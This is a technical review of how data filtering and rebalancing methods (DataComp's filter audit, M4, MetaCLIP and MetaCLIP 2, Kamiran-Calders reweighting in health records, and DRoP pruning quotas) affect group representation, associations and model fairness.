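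Hong and colleagues audited DataComp's filter on 12.8 million pairs, of which 3.84 million passed. The pool has no labels for who appears in a picture, so they had to estimate it. They searched captions for identity words such as "lesbian" and "Muslim". They ran a commercial face analyser, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 images and studied the 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. They also used CLIP's features to match those faces to the closest ones in a database of people who had stated their own race and gender. They identified languages with a language detector, and estimated place from the country codes in web addresses and the locations of the servers.

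Captions with words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people passed filtering much less often than captions with other identity words. Faces that Rekognition labelled male passed about 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Boys and young men passed less often than girls and young women, but above the age of 20 men passed more often than women.

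The largest shift was in language. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and the filter kept 48% of them. Since it kept 30% of all pairs, English rose to about 57% of the surviving captions, and only about 20% of captions in other languages passed. This is expected, since OpenAI trained the filtering model on English. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller but did not always disappear.

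Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups already scarce in the pool also lose a larger share of their items. Their results for race don't fit this pattern well. Faces closest to White people in the reference database made up 66.8% of the sample, yet they passed filtering less often than faces in the Latino and Black groups. Only faces in the Asian group passed less often.

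A group's pass rate also depends on whether the group is identified from captions or from faces. About 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women" passed, roughly twice the rate for the whole pool, but only about a quarter of female faces did. The filter favors captions that describe their pictures, and a caption that mentions a woman probably does so, whereas a picture of a woman may have any caption, including a file name.

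That makes it hard to attribute every gap to how the filter treats people. Some groups may simply appear more often on websites with careful alt text. Stock photo sites had the highest retention rate of any type of website, 20 points above the next. The audit measured the composition of the data but trained no models on it, so it doesn't show how much the loss harms a model's performance on older women, for instance.

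It found that the filter changes the associations between words and gender as well as the number of men and women. Captions containing "career" or "technology" passed more often when they also mentioned a man, and captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they mentioned a woman. A developer could restore the number of women in the data and still leave those associations stronger than they were in the unfiltered pool.

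### Head counts and associations

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, treat these as two separate problems. *Representation bias* concerns how often a group appears. Let $s_k$ be 1 when an example shows group $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and let $\pi_k$ be the group's target share. The bias is the largest gap for any group:

$$\max_k \left|\pi_k - E[s_k]\right|$$

If the target is half men and half women and the data are 80% men, the bias is 0.3. *Association bias* concerns how strongly a group goes together with an attribute. With $y_r$ equal to 1 when an example shows occupation $r$, it is

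$$\max_{k,r} \left|E[y_r \mid s_k = 1] - E[y_r \mid s_k = 0]\right|$$

If 18% of the men in a dataset are doctors and 6% of the women are, the association bias is 0.12, even if the dataset has equal numbers of men and women.

Their method, M4 (short for Multi-Modal Moment Matching), gives every example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and then keeps the example with that probability. Apart from small tolerances, the weights have to satisfy two sets of conditions:

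$$E[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)] = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[q\,(s_k - \pi_k)\,y_r] = 0$$

The first fixes the head count. In the second, only examples that show occupation $r$ contribute. If $r$ is doctor and the target is one half, each female doctor adds $q/2$ and each male doctor subtracts $q/2$, so the total is zero when the weighted numbers of female and male doctors match.

Many sets of weights could satisfy these conditions, so M4 looks for the one that disturbs the data least. It minimises

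$$\tfrac{1}{2}E\left[u\,(q-\eta)^2\right] + V \times (\text{violations of the conditions})$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the data to keep, $u$ is an optional score for how useful an example is, and $V$ sets the price of breaking a condition. The first term keeps each weight close to the average, especially for useful examples. The second lets M4 miss some conditions slightly when it can't meet all of them together.

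An invented dataset of 500 men and 500 women shows what this does. It has no representation bias to begin with, but three times as many male doctors as female ones. The largest subset that meets both conditions is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 90 | 30 |
| Other men | 410 | 410 |
| Female doctors | 30 | 30 |
| Other women | 470 | 410 |

Balancing removes 60 pictures of male doctors, and then 60 of women who aren't doctors to keep the numbers of men and women equal. It keeps 88% of all the pictures but only half of the pictures of doctors.

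M4's association condition always has a target of zero, so M4 serves a different purpose from DALL·E 2's weights, which were meant to make the filtered data match the unfiltered pool. A developer who wanted only to undo a filter could set M4's representation target to the pool's shares, but would have to rewrite the association condition.

### What balancing did to the models

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion English image-caption pairs from WebLI, Google's collection of web images. They used an image classifier and a word search of the captions to detect perceived gender and occupation, and applied the conditions to every combination of the two sources. Otherwise a picture of a woman with the caption "judge" could be missed, because the gender is only in the picture and the occupation is only in the caption. M4 could keep at most 90% of the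 data while satisfying the conditions.

The first version of the balancing dealt only with gender and occupation. The second also removed the association between gender and 42 *proxies*, objects such as briefcases, helmets and sewing machines that a language model had suggested as clues to an occupation. The proxies were included because a model might otherwise still connect pilots with men, since cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

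To measure representation bias, the researchers tested whether the models matched 8,000 ImageNet pictures more closely with "man" or "woman". A model should favor neither word when it has no evidence either way. Balancing the data reduced the preference, and adding proxies reduced it further, especially in models with longer embeddings and more training data. The version of the data used last in training largely determined a model's preference, even when that version was used only for the final tenth.

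For association bias, they compared how strongly models linked occupations to pictures of men and of women in three datasets. Balancing helped here too, but adding the proxies made the result worse, probably because M4 had to meet too many conditions at once. The bias also changed gradually with the time spent training on balanced data, whether that training came first or last. If image generators learn the same way, the brief fine-tuning that OpenAI used for DALL·E 2 was poorly suited to a prompt like "a ceo", where the problem is an association.

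Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how well the models recognised perceived gender on the same three datasets, so the models did not become fairer by losing the ability to tell women from men.

Balancing generally improved classification and hurt retrieval. The classification gains could be small. On Caltech, a set of object photographs, accuracy after ten training examples per class rose from 88.9% to 89.2%, and to 89.6% with proxies. These effects had little to do with fairness. M4 removed about 10% of the data, but the number of images in which a detector found an adult fell by around 25%. Most ImageNet pictures have no label to do with people, so a model trained on fewer people and more objects does better on ImageNet. The same change hurts retrieval on COCO, a standard test, because about 40% of its images have captions that mention people.

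The researchers checked this by randomly dropping pairs with people, without balancing anything, and got the same pattern of better classification and worse retrieval. Replacing words such as "she" and "gentleman" with neutral ones kept the examples and largely avoided the effect on quality, but it would also remove the words a model needs to learn the difference between a mother and a father.

All of those models were trained on data with very little quality filtering. In another experiment, the researchers discarded pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, then compared training with and without balancing, including the proxies. To measure association, they gave the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, say, the nurse. The first three rows below give the largest gap, across occupations, between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

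| | Filtered | Filtered and balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, right image in the top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

Bias fell and every quality score rose, including retrieval. Quality filtering may have prevented balancing from lowering quality, but this experiment also used SigLIP, a version of CLIP with a different training loss, and ten times as many training examples, so any of the three changes could be responsible. Differences of half a point are also weak evidence without repeated runs, and the table gives no margin of error. The remaining gap of 29.9 means that the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time, down from 69%, whereas an unbiased model would choose each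 equally often. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balanced data isn't enough for fair behavior.

### Capping concepts instead of scoring pairs

MetaCLIP, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2024), does without a quality score for each pair. It starts from a list of concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet (a dictionary database), ranging from "dog" to "Taipei 101", and drops any pair whose caption contains none of them. It then thins out the common ones. If $n_c$ captions mention concept $c$ and the cap is $t$, the concept gets a keep probability of

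$$p_c = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_c}\right)$$

MetaCLIP makes a separate random draw for each concept in a caption and keeps the pair if any draw succeeds. Suppose the cap is 20,000 pairs per concept, "cat" appears in 2 million captions and "sofa" in 200,000. The keep probabilities are then 1% and 10%, so a caption with both has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%, chance of being kept. If it also names a landmark that appears in fewer than 20,000 captions, it is always kept. The number of "cat" pairs can therefore exceed the cap, because some are kept for rarer words in their captions.

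With a cap of 20,000, this procedure reduced 1.6 billion English pairs to 400 million. Caps of 15,000 and 35,000 gave slightly worse models. For a larger pool, Xu and colleagues raised the cap to 170,000, which kept 2.5 billion pairs. They chose that cap to keep the share of concept matches in the *tail* (concepts too rare to reach the cap) at 6%.

A model trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for one trained on OpenAI's original CLIP data. Evidently, good training data can be selected without using an older model to score each pair, which avoids passing on that model's biases.

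The cap corrects skew only indirectly, though. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes it as a step towards a uniform distribution over keywords, so the target is closer to equal shares than to the pool's mix. If "man" and "woman" are both above the cap, it will bring their numbers closer together. But it works only on words, so it misses women in pictures whose captions don't mention them. It also doesn't count how often "woman" appears with "nurse", so it doesn't directly control associations. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) makes the more general objection that balanced captions would produce balanced images only if captions described their pictures perfectly. It proposes grouping similar images into clusters and sampling from those as well.

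### What English-only data leaves out

The original MetaCLIP and OpenAI's CLIP both dropped non-English captions before balancing the data. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the harm this does by training SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models per version and showed each model 10 billion pairs.

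| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GLDv2 (landmarks) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL (concepts in five languages) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, image to caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, caption to image | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

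Dollar Street, GLDv2 and GeoDE contain pictures from many countries, while ImageNet and COCO come mostly from Western ones. The English filter gave the best scores on the tests in the last three rows and the worst on the other four, so a developer who looked only at the last three would choose it. A model trained only on English data could mistake Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto.

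Accuracy also varied with household income. On Dollar Street, the English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects from the poorest homes and 62.4% from the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated data from all languages, the gap was 27.4 points. Translation accounted for much of the overall improvement, perhaps because the tests used English labels. Without it, the gains on Dollar Street and GeoDE were no larger than the variation between runs.

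A test without captions gave stronger evidence that the pictures themselves matter. Pouget and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each model's image encoder, using up to 25 pictures per country, to predict where a GeoDE photograph came from. Accuracy was 23% for the model trained on English-only data and 37% for models trained on either version of the global data.

Training mostly on translated global data and then on English for about the last sixth of the run gave 45.9% on landmarks and 70.3% on ImageNet. This was two points better on landmarks than the English-only model, with ImageNet almost unchanged. Mixing equal parts of the two datasets throughout gave 48.3% and 69.7%. The global set already includes the English pairs, so mixing gives them extra weight. Mixing keeps most of the landmark gain and loses less than a point on ImageNet, but it requires training a new model,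 whereas a short English fine-tuning run can adapt an existing one.

The pattern held when Pouget and colleagues added a quality filter that removed about 60% of the data. They built that filter with a model trained on global data, so it was less likely to share the English bias that Hong and colleagues found.

### A cap for each language

*Meta CLIP 2* (Meta FAIR and university partners, 2025) extends MetaCLIP to 329 languages. It gives each language its own concept list and, more importantly, its own cap, just as some developers of text datasets set a separate quality threshold for each language.

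A single cap doesn't work because languages differ so much in volume. Suppose an English word appears in 1.7 million captions and its Spanish equivalent in 170,000. A cap of 170,000 removes about 90% of the English captions with that word and none of the Spanish ones, so Spanish stays full of its most common concepts. MetaCLIP 2 instead measures the tail in English, where it holds 6% of all matches, and chooses each language's cap $t_\ell$ so that its tail holds the same share:

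$$\frac{\sum_{c:\,n_c < t_\ell} n_c}{\sum_c n_c} \approx 0.06$$

If Spanish had the same distribution of concepts as English but a tenth of the data, its cap would be 17,000. The rule balances concepts within each language but doesn't set each language's share of the final dataset, which is still 44% English.

In tests with a small model, removing the English filter while keeping the English concept list lowered ImageNet accuracy from 67.5% to 66.9%. Merging concepts from all languages into one list lowered it to 62.1%, and using separate lists with the same cap lowered it to 61.1%. Language-specific caps mainly helped English at this model size. They raised ImageNet accuracy to 64.7% but left accuracy on Babel-ImageNet, a translated version of ImageNet, at 31.5%.

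Larger models did better, but only with more training. These results are for the largest model:

| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Dollar Street | GLDv2 | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4% | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% |
| All languages | 13 billion | 79.5% | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% |
| All languages | 29 billion | 81.3% | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% |

With 29 billion pairs, the multilingual model was trained on about as much English as the English-only model, plus data in other languages, and beat it on ImageNet. Meta FAIR concludes that English data improves performance in other languages, and vice versa, once a model is big enough. At the next size down, ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8% even with the extra pairs. Some of the larger model's gain might come from longer training, which could have been tested by training an English-only model on 29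 billion pairs.

MetaCLIP 2 also beat mSigLIP, an earlier multilingual model from Google, on Babel-ImageNet (50.2% to 46.4%) and on CVQA, a set of questions in local languages about pictures from different cultures (57.4% to 49.8%). Google's SigLIP 2, whose training data was 90% English, scored higher than MetaCLIP 2 in English, with 83.2% on ImageNet.

The table is also a partial replication of *No Filter*, with different data and a different selection method. The result for landmarks held up well. For the same number of training pairs, adding other languages raised landmark accuracy by 13 points, more than twice the largest gain Pouget and colleagues found. ImageNet accuracy also fell again with that number of pairs, but by a smaller amount, 0.9 points. The result for household objects is much weaker. Accuracy on Dollar Street did not improve until the model saw more than twice as many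 pairs, and then it rose by only 0.7 points. That average covers homes at every income level, so it can't confirm or refute the narrower gap between rich and poor that Pouget and colleagues reported.

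## Reweighting simulated health records

M4, the method that balanced Google's image data, is designed to remove any association between gender and occupation, whether or not a filter created it. In 2012, Kamiran and Calders published weights with a similar purpose for classifiers trained on records of people, and developers still use them widely. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested what these weights do when the difference between two groups is real.

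A record from group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. In one of the study's simulated populations, group A makes up 20% of the records and 13.5% of its members have an illness, compared with 10% in group B. Per 10,000 records, the weights work out as follows:

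| | Records | Records if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 270 | 214 | 0.79 |
| A, healthy | 1,730 | 1,786 | 1.03 |
| B, ill | 800 | 856 | 1.07 |
| B, healthy | 7,200 | 7,144 | 0.99 |

In the weighted data, the illness is equally common in both groups, at 10.7%. All the weights are close to 1, so the effective sample size is still 99.8% of the actual one. Any harm from these weights would come from the target mix, not from added noise.

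### Who gains and who loses

Ionescu and colleagues generated all their records, so they knew that every outcome was correct. A patient's chance of being ill depended on their group and on three other variables, which had the same distribution in both groups. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the records. The prevalence of illness was about 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A and always 10% in group B. The two sizes and three prevalences for group A gave six set-ups. For each one, the researchers generated 10,000 records, trained six classifiers on 7,000 of them with and without the weights, and tested the classifiers on the other 3,000. They repeated this 3,000 times.

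The results below are for ordinary logistic regression, which flagged a patient as ill if their estimated risk was above 50%. When the two groups had the same prevalence, weighting barely changed the results.

When A was a 20% minority with the higher prevalence, its false negative rate (the share of ill patients that the model misses) rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap in false negative rates between A and B shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about 74% of that narrowing came from the model getting worse for A.

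A minority with the lower prevalence did much better. Its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0, and the gap shrank from 15.8 points to 2.6. Only 15% of that narrowing came from extra misses in the majority. In every set-up where prevalence differed, the group with the higher prevalence paid:

| Higher-prevalence group | Prevalence, compared with the other group | Rise in false negative rate | More missed cases per 10,000 members |
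|---|---|---|---|
| 20% minority | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half of the records | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half of the records | 10% and 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% majority | 10% and 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

The weights mostly moved misses from B to A. In the set-up with 82 extra misses in A, B's false negative rate fell by about 2.1 points, which means 21 fewer missed cases per 10,000 members. B is four times as large as A, so in a population of 50,000 the model would miss 82 more people in A and about 85 fewer in B. The total barely changes, but the risk of being missed rises much more for each member of A than it falls for each member of B.

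The other classifiers were a second logistic regression with a mild penalty on large coefficients, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network. Large networks were not tested and may respond to weights differently. For the higher-prevalence minority, the false negative rate rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 points, with the smaller increases in the tree-based models. Unlike the others, the decision tree had a gap of only 0.3 points between the groups without weights, but with them it had a gap of 4.3 points to A's disadvantage.

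Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier in every set-up. A developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that the weights had made the model fairer with no drawbacks.

### Why the smaller group moves most

The weights change the odds of illness within each group. Since an ill member of group $g$ has one weight and a healthy member has another, weighting multiplies the group's odds by the ratio of the two:

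$$\frac{w(g,1)}{w(g,0)} = \frac{P(Y=1)\,/\,P(Y=0)}{P(Y=1\mid g)\,/\,P(Y=0\mid g)}$$

Taking logarithms gives the shift in the group's predicted log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\text{shift}_g = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1) - \text{logit}\,P(Y=1\mid g)$$

For the minority, with a prevalence of 13.5%, the shift is logit(0.107) − logit(0.135), or about −0.26. For the majority, it is logit(0.107) − logit(0.10), or about +0.08. The weights pull both groups towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the majority's because the majority supplies most of the records, so the minority shifts more. With groups of equal size, the shift for the higher-prevalence group is between −0.16 and −0.18, and when that group is the majority, it is only −0.07.

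The formula is exact for a logistic regression that includes group membership, has the right form and has plenty of data. Ionescu and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in the other models.

The shift acts like a separate cut-off for each group, as with the per-group thresholds a developer can set on a filter. A shift of −0.26 multiplies the odds by 0.77. After weighting, the model flags members of A only if the unweighted model would have estimated their risk at above about 57%, compared with about 48% for members of B.

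This also explains why accuracy hardly changed. The patients in A who lost their flag had predicted risks between 50% and 57%, so slightly more than half of them were ill. The share of A that the model flagged fell from 12.6% to 11.1%, or 154 fewer people per 10,000, of whom 82 were ill and 72 were not. Accuracy weights missed cases and false alarms equally, although in medicine they are rarely equally bad. The 72 avoided false alarms therefore nearly offset the 82 new misses.

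The weights reduced the difference between the two groups' flag rates only from 4.1 points to 2.1, even though the illness was equally common in both groups in the weighted training data. Some difference remained because, in the simulation, patients in A have log-odds of illness 0.7 higher than patients in the other group who match them on the other three variables. The overall prevalences, 13.5% and 10%, are only 0.34 apart on the same scale, because the other variables give most patients a risk so close to zero or one that 0.7 makes little difference. The weights remove the 0.34 and leave 0.36, about half of the original 0.7.

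### The same formula in real hospitals

Ionescu and colleagues note that they simulated only one binary outcome and two groups, used a single cut-off of 50%, and tested no other way of reducing bias. They suggest that cut-offs chosen to equalise false negative rates might avoid some of the harm, but they did not test this. Their variables were unrelated to group, whereas in real records postcodes and medical histories often reveal a patient's group. Most importantly, their labels were accurate. If a group's illnesses are under-recorded, the same shift may correct an error instead of causing one.

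It can be hard to tell which case applies, as with postpartum depression. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) used records from 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital to predict who would screen positive on a depression questionnaire after giving birth. Racial and ethnic minority patients screened positive more often than non-Hispanic White patients, with odds about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. Without weights, the models' false negative rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients than for White patients, and with Kamiran and Calders' weights it was 1.8 points higher.

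That is a large improvement in fairness by the usual measure. But Wong and colleagues warned that the weights could bring back a bias against minority patients, who are already more likely to go undiagnosed. They also cited studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with the same diagnosis. If that happened here, the questionnaires undercounted these patients' cases, and the weights lowered an estimate that was already too low.

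Diagnosis records can show the opposite pattern from screening results. At the medical centre that Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) studied in *Preparing for the bedside*, about 6.6% of non-White patients had recorded postpartum depression in 2019, compared with 13.9% of White patients, a ratio of 0.476. In a network of other hospitals, the ratio was 1.005. Liu and colleagues suspected that the centre's figures reflected who had received treatment more than who was ill.

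The weights lower the predicted risk of minority patients at the first hospital and raise it at the second. Raising it would be right if the true rates at the second hospital were equal, but the weights would still bring both groups to the recorded average of 9.8%. If the true rate is near the 13.9% recorded for White patients, that average is too low for both groups, so the weights would reduce the error for minority patients but introduce one for White patients.

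Liu and colleagues therefore also tried weights based on a published rate of one in seven. In the 2019 records, a model retrained without race as an input caught 94% of recorded cases, but only 72% when the weights were also used. The hospital planned a mild response, such as patient education, so missing a case seemed worse than a false alarm, and the researchers chose the model without weights. A modest shift between groups would not normally cause a 22-point drop, so what the weights were meant to do may not fully explain it.

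Weighting can also create a gap where there was little before. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* (2023) compared how well a model detected pain in patients who spoke different languages. Before weighting by language group, the ratio of detection rates for patients who did not speak English was 0.91, where 1 means equality. Afterwards it was 1.35. Weighting by neighbourhood deprivation widened the differences between racial groups, which shows that correcting for one attribute can worsen disparities in another.

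### Undoing a filter or erasing a difference

For data that has been through a filter, the importance weights that aim at the pool have the same denominator as the independence weights:

$$w_{\text{restore}}(g,y) = \frac{P_{\text{pool}}(g,y)}{P_{\text{filtered}}(g,y)} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{independent}}(g,y) = \frac{P_{\text{filtered}}(g)\,P_{\text{filtered}}(y)}{P_{\text{filtered}}(g,y)}$$

The first weighting restores the pool's mix of groups and outcomes, including any association between them that existed before filtering. The second removes any association between group and outcome, whatever its source. A developer can compute the second from only the records that passed the filter, but the first requires counts from the pool.

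Here is an invented case in which the survivors are 2,000 health records, and two quite different pools could have produced them:

| | Survivors | Pool 1 | Kept from pool 1 | Pool 2 | Kept from pool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 100 | 400 | 25% | 200 | 50% |
| A, healthy | 900 | 1,600 | 56% | 1,800 | 50% |
| B, ill | 300 | 400 | 75% | 600 | 50% |
| B, healthy | 700 | 1,600 | 44% | 1,400 | 50% |

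In pool 1, 20% of each group was ill. The filter removed most of the ill members of group A and kept most of those in group B, so it created the whole difference between the groups. In pool 2, 10% of A and 30% of B were ill from the start, and the filter discarded half of the records without changing these percentages.

The independence weights are the same in both cases because they depend only on the survivors: 2 for ill members of A, 0.89 for healthy ones, 0.67 for ill members of B and 1.14 for healthy ones. If the records came from pool 1, these weights also restore it. If they came from pool 2, every weight should be 1. Using the independence weights would then train the model as if 20% of each group were ill. This would shift A's log-odds of illness up by 0.81 and B's down by 0.54, so the model would miss more of the ill patients in B, which has three times as many as A.

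Each pool contains 4,000 records, 2,000 from each group, and 800 ill patients. To distinguish the pools, we therefore need the counts for each combination of group and outcome, not just the amount of data the filter removed, the group sizes and the overall illness rate.

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove a general version. If a filter's decision depends only on group and outcome, it multiplies each group's odds of a positive outcome by the retention rate of the group's positive cases divided by that of its negative cases. For any set of survivors, one can find retention rates that would have produced it from a pool in which group and outcome were independent. Many other histories could also have produced it, and identifying the right one requires outside information. The paper, co-written by Toon Calders, who helped devise the weights, concludes that the weights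 assume a specific kind of selection, one that left the overall rate of the outcome unchanged, as in pool 1.

More detailed records are of limited help. A developer might believe that group makes no difference in the pool once the other variables are known. Favier and colleagues show that, in that case, a filter of this kind would make the odds in one group a fixed multiple of the odds in the other among survivors with the same values of those variables, whatever the values are. A developer could check for that pattern. But Ionescu and colleagues' simulated records also have it (A's odds are about twice B's for any given values, when A has the higher prevalence), and those records were never filtered. The check can therefore rule out some explanations, but it can't confirm that a filter was responsible.

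A developer also cannot safely judge the correction by testing the model on the patients the filter kept. If the filter has removed many of A's ill patients, the remaining members of A have fewer of the traits that go with illness. A model that is perfectly accurate on pool 1 would therefore predict illness less often for the remaining members of A than for those of B. Favier and colleagues prove that this gap remains however much data there is, unless the traits carry no information about the outcome. A developer who adjusts the model until the gap disappears has therefore overcorrected.

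They use this result to explain earlier experiments by Wick and colleagues, in which a model penalised for unequal predictions on filtered data overcorrected, while one that measured the gap on a separate, unbiased sample remained stable. They describe Kamiran and Calders' weights in those experiments inconsistently, grouping the weighted model with the one that overcorrected but also crediting it with correcting selection bias. In their own simulations, the weights worked less well than hoped even when selection was the only problem. They used a random forest, and guess that it may be less sensitive to weights than other models. That would be consistent with the smaller effects that Ionescu and colleagues found for trees.

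The remedy is easy if the developer still has the pool, or a random sample of it, and can count the records in each combination of group and outcome before discarding anything. OpenAI's weights for DALL·E 2 were meant to restore the pool's proportions, since they came from comparing the filtered data with the pool. Such weights cannot replace records missing within a combination, such as the most severe cases among A's ill patients.

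The same choice comes up for web text, where the "outcome" might be a document's topic. Many of the Eastern Asian sites that Lucy and colleagues studied were about industrial equipment. If a developer weighted the filtered pages until region and topic were independent, pages on that topic would count for less if they came from Eastern Asia and more if they came from elsewhere, until they made up the same share of every region's pages. Weights based on the pool would keep Eastern Asia's emphasis on industrial equipment and correct only what the filter had changed.

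## DRoP: quotas for each class when a dataset is pruned

The weights that Ionescu and colleagues tested did not depend on the model's performance on each group. A developer can instead measure the model's errors and give a larger share of the training data to the classes where it makes more of them. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) does this with quotas for *data pruning*.

Data pruning shrinks a dataset to reduce the compute needed for training. A developer briefly trains a preliminary model, uses it to score each item by how much a model seems to learn from it, and keeps the items with the highest scores. The score acts as a filter, but on data that people have already cleaned and labelled, and it removes items because they are redundant rather than bad.

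### Scores that remove whole classes

One such score, EL2N, measures how far the preliminary model's predictions are from the right answer early in training. GraNd measures how strongly an item would change the model. Forgetting counts how often the model learns an item and later gets it wrong. Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the probability the model gives the correct label fluctuates during training.

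Vysogorets and colleagues compared these scores on sets of labelled photographs, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. With VGG-19, a standard image network, Dynamic Uncertainty arguably gave the best average accuracy. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes completely, so a model trained on the rest couldn't learn to recognise them. It cut most from the classes that a model trained on all the data classified least accurately. Perhaps the preliminary model gives very hard images a low probability throughout training, so that probability fluctuates as little as it does for images the model learns immediately.

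Average accuracy can easily hide this. If a model's accuracy on five of the 100 classes falls from 40% to zero, its average accuracy drops by only two points.

EL2N, GraNd and Forgetting did less damage and tended to remove more examples from easy classes than from hard ones. Even so, they raised worst-class accuracy only slightly, if at all, over training on the full dataset.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported a more optimistic result in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. Pruning with the best scores removed 20% of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy, and a preliminary analysis showed no substantial differences in the effect across classes. Removing 20% is a mild test, though, because even random removal lowered top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's top five guesses) only from 90.8% to 89.9%, compared with 90.7% for the best score. They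 also found that every score made the classes more unequal in size, which hurt performance. They partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments, so their result applies to pruning with that correction in place.

### Quotas from error rates

DRoP (short for distributionally robust pruning) sets a quota for each class from the preliminary model's accuracy. Let $r_k$ be its accuracy for class $k$ on images held back from training, $N_k$ the number of items in the class, $N$ the total, and $d$ the share of the dataset to keep. The retention rate for class $k$ is

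$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,(1-r_k)$$

Here $Z$ is the average error rate, so a class with twice the average error has twice the average retention rate. DRoP then picks items at random within each class.

If two classes have 1,000 items each, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, and the developer keeps half the data, then $Z$ is 0.25. The retention rates are 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 20% and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 80%, so the developer keeps 200 items from the easy class and 800 from the hard one.

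If the developer keeps three-quarters of the data instead, the formula sets quotas of 300 and 1,200, but the hard class has only 1,000 examples. DRoP keeps all of them and adds the other 200 to the easy class's quota, raising it to 500. With more classes, it divides the excess in proportion to their error rates and repeats this until no quota exceeds the size of its class. The correction therefore weakens as the developer keeps more data. The ratio between the classes is 1:4 when half the data remains, 1:2 when three-quarters remains, and 1:1 when all of it does.

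The pool in this example was evenly split, and DRoP makes it 20% to 80% to improve results for the worst class. It is therefore no use to a developer who only wants to reverse a filter's effect. It also treats every error as a sign that the class needs more examples. If a class is hard because many of its labels are wrong, a larger quota mostly adds more wrong labels.

### Why random choice works better

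Vysogorets and colleagues explain the method with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Every item is a number on a line. The easy class follows a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the hard class follows one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier chooses a cut-off $t$ and assigns everything above it to the hard class. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the error rates are

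$$R_{\text{easy}}(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1-t}{0.5}\right), \qquad R_{\text{hard}}(t) = \Phi(t-1)$$

With equal numbers from each class, a cut-off of −0.17 gives the fewest total errors, with error rates of 4.8% on the easy class and 12.1% on the hard class. Moving the cut-off to −0.33 makes both error rates 9.1%, which is the lowest possible error rate for the worst class. The average error rises from 8.5% to 9.1%.

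Ordinary training minimises total errors, so it will choose −0.33 only if the class sizes make that the best cut-off. This happens when there are two hard items for every easy one, the same ratio as their standard deviations. At −0.33, the centre of each class is 1.33 of its own standard deviations away, so the hard class's wider curve is half as tall there as the easy class's. Doubling the number of hard items makes the heights equal, and moving the cut-off slightly in either direction then adds as many errors in one class as it removes in the other.

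A deep network has no single standard deviation for each class that a developer can easily measure, so DRoP uses error rates instead. In this example the error rates are in a ratio of 1:2.5, which makes DRoP overcorrect slightly. With half the data kept, the formulas give errors of 11.1% for the easy class and 8.2% for the hard one. The easy class is now the worst, though its error is still lower than the worst class's error was before.

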